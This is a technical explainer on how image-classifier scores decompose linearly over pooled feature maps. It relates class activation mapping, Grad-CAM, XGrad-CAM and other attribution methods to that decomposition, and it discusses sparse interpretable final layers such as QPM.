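# Explaining Deep Networks as Linear Functions of Their Pooled Features, and the Link to Gradient-Based Attribution

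## Feature maps, pooling and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a numerical score for each class, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer", on a fixed list. Convolutional neural networks are classifiers that compute these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic. Their late layers hold a stack of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the picture. Many networks then average each grid to a single number and compute the class scores from these averages.

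In some of these networks, the score is exactly a weighted sum of the averages. In others, the path from the grids to the score is more complicated, but researchers still describe it with a weighted sum, using derivatives of the score to get the weights. In both cases, the weighted sum splits the score into shares, one for each pattern, which people use to explain a classification. How useful these explanations are depends on a few basic facts about averages, weighted sums and derivatives.

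### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small arrays of learned weights, often three positions high and three wide. The layer places each filter over one position of its input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products, and moves to the next position with the same weights. Each sum then usually passes through a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting grid, with one number per position, is the filter's feature map, or channel. Each position in a channel is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation. A layer has one channel per filter, so its neurons form a block with width, height and depth, as in the Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks*.

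The next layer takes this block as its input, and so on up the network. The explanations discussed here usually start from the last convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the best-known gradient-based method for such layers, explains that deeper layers capture higher-level visual content, but the fully connected layers that often follow the convolutional layers lose information about where things are in the image. The last convolutional layer is therefore the best compromise between capturing high-level content and preserving location.

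*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), for example, describes the ResNet family of classifiers. These networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. The versions with 18 and 34 layers have 512 of these maps, and those with 50 layers or more have 2,048. The network averages each map, passes the averages through one fully connected layer with 1,000 outputs, one per class, and applies a softmax. The 50-layer version therefore reduces 100,352 neurons to 2,048 averages, from which it computes 1,000 scores.

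Let $A^k_{ij}$ stand for the activation of the neuron at row i and column j of channel k, and Z for the number of positions in a map, 49 in a ResNet. Global average pooling replaces the whole map by its mean, the pooled feature

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j A^k_{ij}.$$

If four neighbouring neurons in a 7 by 7 map have activation 4.9 and the other 45 have activation zero, the sum is 19.6 and $F^k$ is 0.4. $F^k$ would be the same if those four activations were in the opposite corner, or if a single neuron had activation 19.6 and the rest had zero. Pooling preserves the total amount of a pattern in the map, but not its location. It is also linear, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, and it gives every input the same weight, so raising any one of the 49 activations by 1 raises $F^k$ by 1/49.

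Sources use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. *Feature Visualization*, an online article about the patterns that parts of a network respond to, distinguishes neurons from channels as just described. Selvaraju and colleagues write of "neuron importance weights" when they mean one weight per channel. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced an earlier method called class activation mapping, uses "unit" for channel and defines $F^k$ as the sum over positions without dividing by Z. Under that definition, the map above would have a pooled feature of 19.6, and its weight would have to be 49 times smaller to give the same score.

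The head is the part of the network between the chosen feature maps and the class scores. In a ResNet it comprises only the averaging and one fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, the bias. In VGG-16, an older network, the head contains several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. The head's output for one class is the class score y. The softmax comes afterwards and turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one:

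$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_d e^{y_d}}.$$

Explaining a class's score is different from explaining its probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If the second score rises to 2, that probability falls to 0.5, although the first score hasn't changed. The scores can be linear in the pooled features, but the probabilities never are. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, allows either the score or the probability to be explained. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before the softmax, and y has that meaning throughout.

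Lin and colleagues proposed global average pooling for image classification in 2013, in a design called "Network in Network", and only part of the motivation was explanation. The *Network in Network (NiN)* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* stresses the memory that the large fully connected layers of the time required. In a ResNet with 2,048 channels, a layer from all 100,352 neurons to 1,000 classes would need about 100 million weights, while a layer from the channel averages needs about two million. Lin and colleagues went further and had one map per class in the last layer, so that the mean of each map was the score for its class. They also complained that fully connected layers make it hard to interpret how information about the categories relates to the convolutional layers below. ResNet keeps the average but gives up the one-to-one match between maps and classes, because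 it puts a layer of weights between them and, in some versions, has many more maps than classes.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient of the class score y with respect to a neuron's activation, $\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$, is the rate at which y changes when that activation changes very slightly and all others in the layer stay fixed. Software computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass through the network, which is a large part of why people use them.

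An attribution is a number that a method assigns to a pixel, neuron or channel as its share of the score. Wang and colleagues note that an image with d features gives d unknown shares but only one known output, so there are infinitely many solutions without further conditions. For a linear function, one solution is obvious, and most methods for deep networks try to extend it.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which produce a capital C after ten years:

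$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs only the coefficients. A dollar returns 1.05 dollars in the first investment and 10 dollars in the second, whatever the investor already owns. Suppose instead that the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, and asks where the resulting 115,000 dollars came from. The first investment supplied 1.05 times 100,000, or 105,000 dollars, and the second supplied 10 times 1,000, or 10,000. (The paper gives the second share as 1,000, which is a slip, since its own total is 115,000.) The first investment therefore supplied more than ten times as much of the capital as the second, even though the second has a coefficient nearly ten times as large.

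Coefficient times value is the natural measure of each investment's share of the capital for three reasons. The shares add up to the capital. Each share is exactly the amount that would be missing if the investor had never made that investment, regardless of what happened to the other one. The share also does not depend on the units. If we record $x_1$ in thousands of dollars, its coefficient rises from 1.05 to 1,050, but the product is still 105,000.

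Channels in a network have no natural units, so a channel's weight depends on the scale of its activations. Doubling every activation in a channel and halving the weights that a linear head gives it leaves the product of weight and pooled feature, and therefore every class score, unchanged. Similarly, defining $F^k$ as a sum instead of a mean changes the weight by a factor of 49 but leaves the product the same. A ranking of channels by weight alone therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale.

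The coefficient, or gradient, measures sensitivity, and the product of gradient and value measures contribution. Ancona and colleagues call the corresponding attributions "local" and "global". These terms are awkward because most of the field, including Nielsen and colleagues, uses "global" for an explanation of the whole model and "local" for an explanation of a single prediction. In that sense, the investor's two questions can both be local. Nielsen and colleagues also write that the parameters of a linear model themselves represent the contributions of the features. The investment example shows that this is wrong, unless "contribution" means the return on the next dollar. Papers on attribution often use "importance" for both sensitivity and contribution, so a reader has to check each time whether the formula includes the feature's value.

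In a deep network the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. The contribution of a neuron becomes

$$A^k_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

or gradient times activation, and that of a pooled feature becomes $F^k\cdot\partial y/\partial F^k$. The older name for the same recipe, when it applies to pixels, is gradient times input. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe it as roughly treating the complex network as a linear model. Whether that is harmless depends on the network and, as it turns out, on the image.

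A share is also measured against a baseline, the value that stands for the feature's absence. In the investment example it was zero. Nielsen and colleagues list other choices for images, such as a random number or an average over the data set. Changing the baseline changes the shares. If we compare this investor with a typical one who puts 90,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second, the first share becomes 1.05 times 10,000, or 10,500, and the second is still 10,000. The shares now add up to 20,500, the difference between the two investors' capital. A bias in the formula has a similar effect. It belongs to neither investment, so the shares add up to the capital minus the bias.

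Zero is a more meaningful baseline for feature maps than for pixels, where it only means black. A ResNet's last block ends with a ReLU, so its final activations are never negative, and $F^k$ can be zero only if every neuron in the channel is zero. In that case, the filter detects its pattern nowhere in the image.

### What a linear description would have to deliver

Linear models are attractive because they remove disputes about attribution. Ancona and colleagues compare five methods, four that use gradients or modified gradients and one that deletes features one at a time. They prove that all five correctly predict the effect of removing any set of features if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that in this case all five give the same numbers. Their intuition is that one number per feature is not enough to represent features that act jointly. They also found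 that a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative came close to linear behavior. Each word contributed almost independently of its context, and the methods agreed.

Linearity in the pooled features is a much weaker condition than linearity in the pixels, which nobody expects of a deep image classifier. It applies only to the head, so the layers below can be arbitrarily complicated. The explanation therefore goes no further back than the feature maps. It gives each channel a share in the score but doesn't show what in the image the channel responds to.

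Three questions decide how far this description holds.

1. Is the class score linear in the pooled features? That is, does $y = b + \sum_k w_k F^k$ hold with the same weights $w_k$ and bias b for every image? *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) writes the score more generally as some function $h(F^1, \dots, F^K)$, which already assumes that the head makes no use of the positions within a map.
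2. Do the attributions add up to the score, or to its difference from the score at the baseline? The usual name for this property is completeness.
3. Do the attributions predict what happens when someone actually sets a feature to its baseline and runs the head again? The measured change in the score is the removal effect.

If the score is linear in the pooled features, the other two answers follow for a baseline of zero. The products $w_k F^k$ sum to y minus the bias, and setting $F^k$ to zero lowers the score by $w_k F^k$. Without linearity, the two answers have to be checked separately and can change from one image to the next. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x for x ≤ 1 and 1 for larger x. Here x stands for a pooled feature. At x = 0.5, the output is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times value is 0.5, and removing the feature lowers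 the output by 0.5. At x = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so gradient times value is zero, even though removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Wang and colleagues warn that deleting a feature also introduces noise, which can itself damage the prediction, so it is hard to tell how much of a drop comes from losing the feature and how much from the noise.

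## When the score is exactly linear in the pooled features

A ResNet's class scores are exactly linear in the pooled features, with the same weights and bias for every image:

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k F^k.$$

Channel k contributes exactly $w_k F^k$ to the score, relative to a baseline of zero. Since $F^k$ is an average over the positions in the channel's map, this contribution also splits exactly among those positions.

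### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* used this second split to show which parts of an image count towards a class. Substituting the definition of $F^k$ and changing the order of the two sums gives

$$y - b = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid of values $M_{ij}$ is the class activation map. It has the same height and width as each feature map, and users enlarge it to the size of the image and display it as a heat map.

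Take two channels with 2 by 2 maps. Channel 1 has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and weight 2, channel 2 has activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and weight −0.5, and the bias is 0.5. Both pooled features equal 1, so the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. Each neuron's share is its activation times the channel's weight, divided by 4:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
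| Channel 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Class activation map | 1.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 1.5 |

The last column holds the channel contributions, and the bottom row holds the map. Each adds up to 1.5, the score minus the bias. If we set both neurons at position 1 to zero, the score falls from 2.0 to 0.125, a drop of exactly 1.875.

The original paper sets the bias to zero because it has little effect on accuracy. It also defines $F^k$ as a sum, so its formula for the map has no factor 1/Z. Applying that formula to a network that averages gives 7.5 and −0.5 in the example, four times the correct values. The heat map looks the same, but its values no longer add up to the score minus the bias.

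The split over positions depends on averaging. Some networks take the maximum of each map instead. Their scores can still be linear in the pooled features, but only the highest activation in each channel affects the score. If the example used maximum pooling, setting any single neuron of channel 2 to zero would not change the score, because the other three would still have the maximum value of 1.

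An exact contribution to one class score is not yet a contribution to the classification. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, and for two classes c and d these differences are linear too:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_d} = y_c - y_d = (b_c - b_d) + \sum_k (w_{ck} - w_{dk})\,F^k.$$

Suppose a second class gives channel 1 a weight of 3. The channel then adds 2 to the first class's score but 3 to the second's, so it reduces the first class's lead over the second by 1. If we added 10 to channel 1's weight in every class, its contribution to each score would rise by 10, but every class probability would stay the same. To explain why the network predicted one class over another, we therefore need the difference between the channel's contributions to the two scores.

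### Why the attribution methods agree

With a linear head, gradient times value and the removal effect both equal $w_k F^k$. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual value and multiplies this average by the difference between the two. The gradient of a linear head is $w_k$ everywhere, so with a zero baseline integrated gradients also gives $w_k F^k$. In the example, removing channel 1 lowers the score from 2.0 to 0, and removing channel 2 raises it from 2.0 to 2.5. Removing both lowers the score to the bias of 0.5, and this drop of 1.5 is the sum of the separate effects, $2.0$ and $-0.5$.

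Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, proved what this agreement means for the usual tests of attribution methods. They worked with concepts, which are directions in the space of activations that can combine many channels. Single channels are the special case of one channel per concept. They considered three tests:

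- **Deletion** sets features to zero one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and records how quickly the score falls.
- **Insertion** starts with every feature at zero and restores them one at a time, again starting with the highest.
- **μFidelity** takes random sets of features of a fixed size and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop in the score when all of them are set to zero.

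They proved that if the head is linear, four methods get the best possible result on all three tests (deletion, insertion and μFidelity): gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing one feature at a time) and RISE, which averages the score over many random maskings that leave the feature in question intact. With a linear head, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which other features are present. For deletion and insertion, taking the largest remaining contribution at each step is therefore always optimal, so any method that ranks the features by contribution is optimal too. For μFidelity, the drop in the score is the sum of the removed contributions, so its correlation with the summed attributions of the removed features is exactly 1.

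The result is weaker than it sounds, because all three tests set features to zero, and on a linear head a feature's contribution is by definition how much the score drops when that feature is set to zero. A method can also pass all three tests without giving the contributions. RISE, for example, gives each feature half its contribution plus the same constant. In the two-channel example, channel 1 gets 2.25 and channel 2 gets 1.0. Channel 2's value is positive although the channel lowers the score, and the two values add up to 3.25 instead of 1.5.

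Some gradient methods are not optimal even when the score is linear. The plain gradient gives only each feature's weight, which measures the score's sensitivity to the feature instead of the feature's contribution. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the features, and because the gradient of a linear function is constant, it gives the same weights. VarGrad uses the variance of those gradients, which is zero for every feature.

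Fel and colleagues mistakenly include an extra factor of one half in their formula for integrated gradients. Their theorems still hold, because a positive factor changes neither a ranking nor a correlation. More importantly, the concepts reproduce the original activations only approximately. With the extraction method they recommend, the relative error for a ResNet-50 was 0.57. The theorems apply to the score that the head computes from this reconstruction, which can differ from the score for the real image. Pooled features need no reconstruction, so their contributions add up to the real score.

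### Which networks have a linear head

A single nonlinear step between the averages and the scores is enough to break exact linearity. Common architectures differ in this respect:

| Network | From the last feature maps to the class scores | Linear in the pooled features? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Averaging, one linear layer | Yes |
| DenseNet | Averaging, one linear layer | Yes |
| GoogLeNet | Averaging, one linear layer | Yes |
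| VGG-16 | Maximum pooling over small windows, flattening, three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them | No |
| MobileNetV3 | Averaging, a layer with a nonlinear activation function, one linear layer | No |
| ConvNeXt | Averaging, LayerNorm, one linear layer | No |
| Vision transformers that normalize their tokens before averaging, such as Swin | Averaging, one linear layer | Yes |
| Vision transformers that normalize after averaging | Averaging, LayerNorm, one linear layer | No |

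Whether the score is exactly linear also depends on where we take the feature maps. DenseNet passes its last maps through a ReLU before averaging them, so its score is linear in the averages of the maps after this ReLU, but not in the averages of the maps before it.

In VGG-16, flattening is an obstacle as well as the ReLUs. It lets the head treat the same activation differently at different positions, so the averages don't determine the score. In MobileNetV3, the score is a nonlinear function of the averages. It is linear in the outputs of the extra layer, but these are single numbers without positions, so they don't yield a class activation map. ConvNeXt's LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the pooled features and divides by their spread, so a change in one channel alters the contributions of all the others.

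A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. If the network averages these tokens, each entry of the vector corresponds to a channel. Many vision transformers instead compute the scores from one extra token that doesn't represent any patch, so they have no pooled features.

A network can be given a linear head afterwards, but it loses some accuracy. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, averaging and one linear layer. They then trained the networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes. The share of validation images for which the top class was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent for VGG and from 42.6 to 51.1 percent for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced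 AlexNet's error to 44.9 percent. The linear account is exact for these rebuilt networks but doesn't explain the originals.

### Making the weighted sum short enough to read

A ResNet-50 adds up 2,048 products for each class, which is too many for a person to take in, but listing only the largest few can mislead. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this on a ResNet-50 with 74.03 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 58.46 percent when they kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and to 55.22 percent when they dropped those ten and kept the rest. The top ten were therefore not enough to preserve the model's accuracy, and the remaining features did nearly as well without them.

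Their remedy was to replace the final layer with one in which most weights are exactly zero. They left the features as they were and fitted new weights with the elastic net, a standard statistical method that adds a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_k w_k^2 + \alpha\sum_k |w_k|\right).$$

The term with absolute values pushes small weights to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. Repeating the fit for many values of λ gives a series of layers ranging from dense to empty, and the user picks a compromise. Existing software couldn't handle data on the scale of ImageNet, so the researchers wrote a solver that computes the whole series in hours on one GPU.

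They found that an accurate layer for ImageNet needs only about 20 features per class. The layer they chose for closer study had an accuracy of 72.24 percent, 1.79 percentage points below the dense layer. Keeping only its ten largest weights per class gave 69.78 percent, while keeping only the other weights gave 10.84 percent. For this layer, a short list of features describes most of what the readout does.

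They also tested whether people could use such lists. Annotators saw pictures of five features that the final layer used for some class, with their weights but without the name of the class. They then chose which of three images they thought the network would score highest for that class. They were correct in 63 percent of cases for the sparse layer and 36 percent for the dense one, where guessing would give 33 percent. Part of this gap arises because five features are a large share of those used for a sparse class and a tiny share of the 2,048 used for a dense one, but people reading an explanation of a dense layer would also be able to look at only a few of its features.

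A readable final layer can also reveal unwanted behavior. Wong and colleagues applied the method to a language model that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments without relying on words for religious, national and other groups. In the sparse version, such words were prominent among the features that counted against toxicity. Wong and colleagues then appended "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly classified as toxic. In the examples they show, the score fell from just above the 0.5 threshold to just below it.

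Fixed features no longer suffice when each class uses far fewer than 20 of them. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) therefore retrain the features too. Their model uses 50 features in total and assigns five to each class. All weights are 0 or 1 and there is no bias, so a class score is the sum of five pooled features. The researchers first train an ordinary network with an extra loss term that encourages its features to respond to different places in the image. An optimization program then chooses the 50 features and the assignments together. It favors features that correlate with their assigned classes and differ from one another, and it never gives two classes the same five. Finally, the researchers fix the assignments and train the rest of the network to fit them.

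They compared the result with a dense layer and with the solver of Wong and colleagues at five features per class, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of bird species and a collection of car models:

| Final layer | Features per class | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Birds (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| Sparse, features unchanged | 5 | 58.0 | 78.0 | 86.8 |
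| QPM | 5 | 74.2 | 85.1 | 91.8 |

Most of the improvement on ImageNet seems to come from retraining. An older model from the same group selects features with Wong and colleagues' solver, then retrains them, and reaches 72.7 percent. Another of the group's models, which also allows negative weights, reaches 74.3 percent, slightly higher than QPM.

Zero-one weights make comparisons between classes very short. In QPM, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four of their five features, so the difference between their scores is the difference between the two remaining features, which respond to the head. As this explanation predicts, the network misclassified a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a picture that didn't show the head.

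The same group has since given up some of this linearity to improve accuracy. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report 99 percent of the accuracy of ordinary networks and more than halve the remaining gap on ImageNet. Their model applies a ReLU to the feature vector before the final sum. The score is therefore linear in the rectified features, but features below the threshold contribute nothing.

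### What the weighted sum leaves unexplained

An exact linear account of the score describes only the head. It would be equally exact if every convolutional layer below the head had random weights, and in a ResNet-50 those layers contain more than 90% of the parameters.

This matters more because a feature usually doesn't stand for one recognizable thing, even when researchers have trained it to be readable. On ImageNet, QPM uses five of its 50 features for each of the 1,000 classes, so the average feature belongs to 100 classes, and it is hard to imagine one visual property that matters equally to all of them. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tried to count how many separate patterns each feature combines. For every feature, they recorded which ReLUs in the earlier layers were active on the images that triggered it, then grouped the images by these records. They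 found an average of 2.58 groups per feature for the birds, 2.38 for the cars and 4.93 for ImageNet.

These counts depend on the grouping method. An alternative with similar predictive benefits found 5.50 groups per feature for the cars. There is stronger evidence that the features are mixed at all. When the researchers trained QPM on birds and cars together, many features served classes of both kinds, and with a ResNet-50 their method separated the birds from the cars in every such feature without being told which was which. Splitting the features also gave smaller sets in a standard procedure that outputs a set of candidate classes and guarantees how often it includes the right one. On ImageNet, with a guarantee of 88 percent, the sets were 66 percent as large as without splitting.

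A reader can know that feature 12 contributed exactly 1.3 to the score and still not know whether the network responded to a wing or a wheel. The split model distinguishes the two, but its head is no longer linear because it takes the maximum over the patterns within each feature and uses the class scores to decide which pattern is present.

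## Grad-CAM as a linear model of the pooled features

Class activation mapping takes its channel weights from a linear layer directly after the average pooling, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify VGG-16 to use it. Grad-CAM calculates the weights from gradients instead, so it works with any differentiable head, including the original one in VGG-16. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM produces the same map as class activation mapping, apart from a final ReLU. In VGG-16, it still produces a weighted sum of feature maps, but that sum may not match the class score.

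### The algorithm

Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map for one image and one class in four steps:

1. They run the image through the network and record the class score y and the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, after its ReLU.
2. They run a backward pass from y to these maps, which gives the gradient for every neuron.
3. They average the gradients over each map to get one weight per channel:

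$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. They multiply each map by its weight, add the products position by position, and replace negative sums with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM displays the enlarged grid as a heat map, as class activation mapping does. It takes one forward pass and part of one backward pass, and y can be any differentiable output. For a network that answers questions about pictures, y was the score of an answer. When the question was about the color of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

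Grad-CAM's maps locate objects about as well as class activation maps do. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with the object's true position. Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 got the class or the box wrong for 56.51 percent of images, compared with 57.20 percent for class activation mapping on the rebuilt network. With five guesses per image, the error rates were 46.41 percent for Grad-CAM and 45.14 percent for class activation mapping.

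The Grad-CAM paper calls the weight $\alpha_k$ a "partial linearization" of the network above the feature maps. Linearizing a function at a point means replacing it with the linear function that has the same value and slopes there. Grad-CAM's linearization is partial because it keeps only one slope per channel, where a full linearization would keep one per neuron, and because it drops the value of the score.

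### Why Grad-CAM reduces to class activation mapping

Suppose the head averages each map and applies one linear layer without a bias, so that $y = \sum_k w_k F^k$. The proof in the appendix of Selvaraju and colleagues starts from the definition of the pooled feature as a mean, which gives $\partial F^k/\partial A^k_{ij} = 1/Z$. The chain rule then connects the weight to the gradient at any one position:

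$$w_k = \frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k} = \frac{\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}}{\partial F^k/\partial A^k_{ij}} = Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Summing both sides over all Z positions gives

$$Z\,w_k = Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_k = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = Z\,\alpha_k.$$

Grad-CAM's weight is therefore the weight of the linear layer divided by Z. A bias would not change this, because its derivative is zero.

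In the main text of the same paper, $\alpha_k$ equals $w_k$, without the factor $1/Z$. The factor disappears when the software rescales the map for display, as noted in the appendix, but it matters for a linear account of the score. With $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$, the map before the final ReLU is exactly the grid $M_{ij}$ of the previous section, and its values add up to the score minus the bias. In that section's example, the linear layer's weights for the two channels were 2 and −0.5, and each map had four positions, so the gradients are 0.5 everywhere in channel 1 and −0.125 everywhere in channel 2. Multiplying the maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) by these gradients and adding the results gives (1.875, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125), as before.

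Not all later papers use the mean. *PCA- and SVM-Grad-CAM for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Omae, 2025) defines the weight as the sum of the gradients, which makes the map's values Z times too large, as in the original formula for class activation maps.

### The linear model and its missing constant

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* extends this account to heads that are not linear, with the score as a function $h(F^1,\dots,F^K)$ of the pooled features. The chain rule then gives every neuron in channel k the same gradient, $\frac{1}{Z}\,\partial h/\partial F^k$, so $Z\alpha_k = \partial h/\partial F^k$. Adding up the map before its ReLU then gives

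$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, Z F^k = \sum_k \frac{\partial h}{\partial F^k}\,F^k = g(F).$$

Deng and colleagues write that Grad-CAM explains the network as this function g(F). In a ResNet, the slopes $\partial h/\partial F^k$ are the fixed weights $w_k$. In networks with a nonlinear layer after the averaging, such as MobileNetV3, the slopes can change from one image to the next, so g can be a different linear model for each image.

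Deng and colleagues credit Selvaraju and colleagues with proving that Grad-CAM explains a network as a linear function of its pooled features. That proof covers only heads that average the feature maps and then apply a linear layer, where g(F) is the score minus the bias. Deng and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM gives each neuron exactly its first-order term in g. This theorem holds because g is linear once the slopes are fixed, and it doesn't show that g is close to the score.

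The *General Taylor Framework* paper gives a reason to expect that it might be. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at one point from its value and slopes at another. Starting from the actual pooled features and estimating the score at zero gives

$$h(0) \approx h(F) - \sum_k \frac{\partial h}{\partial F^k}F^k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h(F) - h(0) \approx g(F).$$

The approximation is only as good as the assumption that the slopes stay the same all the way down to zero.

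Take a head with one channel and the score $h(F) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F - 1)$. At F = 2 the score is 3 and the slope is 3, so g(F) is 6, twice the score. Raising F to 2.1 raises both the score and g by 0.3. The linear model is therefore right about small changes but wrong about the total. To match the score at F = 2, it would need a constant of −3:

$$h(F) = -3 + 3F \quad\text{for } F > 1.$$

In a linear head, the corresponding constant is the bias. In a head with ReLUs, it comes from the biases of all the layers above the feature maps. It can't appear in a Grad-CAM map, because the map contains only products of weights and activations. Deng and colleagues include a constant, the output at an input of zero, in the linear model behind gradient times input, but not in the one for Grad-CAM. Including it would not help here, since h(0) is 0 and the constant needed is −3.

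Two heads that Omae studied show how much the constant can matter. In one, principal component analysis (PCA) follows a fully connected layer. PCA subtracts each feature's average over a sample of images, then combines the results into a few components. The subtraction adds a constant to each component but doesn't change the gradients. If a component were F − 5 and F were 2, the map would add up to 2, but the component would be −3. Omae warns that a strongly positive map doesn't imply a positive component.

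The other head is a support vector machine, a classifier that can score an image by its similarity to stored training examples. With the common Gaussian kernel, the similarity at distance d is $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$, where γ is a setting of the classifier. The similarity is highest at d = 0, but Omae proves that its gradient is largest at $d = 1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$ and shrinks to zero as the example gets closer. A stored example that matches the image exactly therefore adds as much to the score as it can, but adds nothing to the channel weights, because its whole contribution is in the missing constant.

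### When the score depends on position

The model g(F) also requires the score to be a function of the pooled features. VGG-16 doesn't meet this requirement because its head can weight positions differently, although Selvaraju and colleagues used it for most of their image classification experiments.

For example, suppose a head has one channel and four positions, and its score is the first activation minus the other three, so the position weights are (1, −1, −1, −1). The map (4, 0, 0, 0) has a score of 4, and the map (0, 4, 0, 0) has a score of −4. Both maps have the same pooled feature, F = 1, so no function of F can give both scores.

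The derivative $\partial y/\partial F$ is then undefined. To raise F by 0.25, we have to add a total of 1 to the four activations. If we add it at the first position, the score rises by 1, and if we add it at the second, the score falls by 1. The derivative gets a value only once we say how the map changes. Suppose each activation changes at a rate $v_{ij}$ while the other channels stay fixed. Then

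$$\frac{dy}{dF^k} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,v_{ij}}{\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}}.$$

Two choices of $v_{ij}$ lead to two published methods, although neither paper derives its weights in this way.

**Shifting** the map changes every activation by the same amount, so $v_{ij} = 1$. This gives

$$\frac{dy}{dF^k} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = Z\,\alpha_k,$$

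which is Grad-CAM's weight times Z.

**Scaling** the map changes every activation in proportion to its current value, so $v_{ij} = A^k_{ij}$. This gives

$$\frac{dy}{dF^k} = \frac{1}{F^k}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = Z\,\alpha^X_k, \qquad \alpha^X_k = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{m,n} A^k_{mn}}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The weight $\alpha^X_k$ comes from XGrad-CAM, which Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*. XGrad-CAM also averages the gradients, but weights each one in proportion to the activation at its position.

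Multiplying each derivative by F = 1 gives the two linear models' values for the example:

| Map | Pooled feature | True score | Shifting (Grad-CAM) | Scaling (XGrad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| (0, 4, 0, 0) | 1 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

Grad-CAM's value even has the wrong sign for the first map, though it correctly measures the channel's contribution relative to a different baseline. Subtracting 1 from every activation turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (3, −1, −1, −1), which has a mean of zero and raises the score by 2, to 6. Relative to this shifted map, the channel therefore contributes −2. But the shifted map is not empty, and no layer that ends in a ReLU could produce its negative values. Scaling ends at (0, 0, 0, 0), so it is the better choice if zero is to stand for the pattern's absence.

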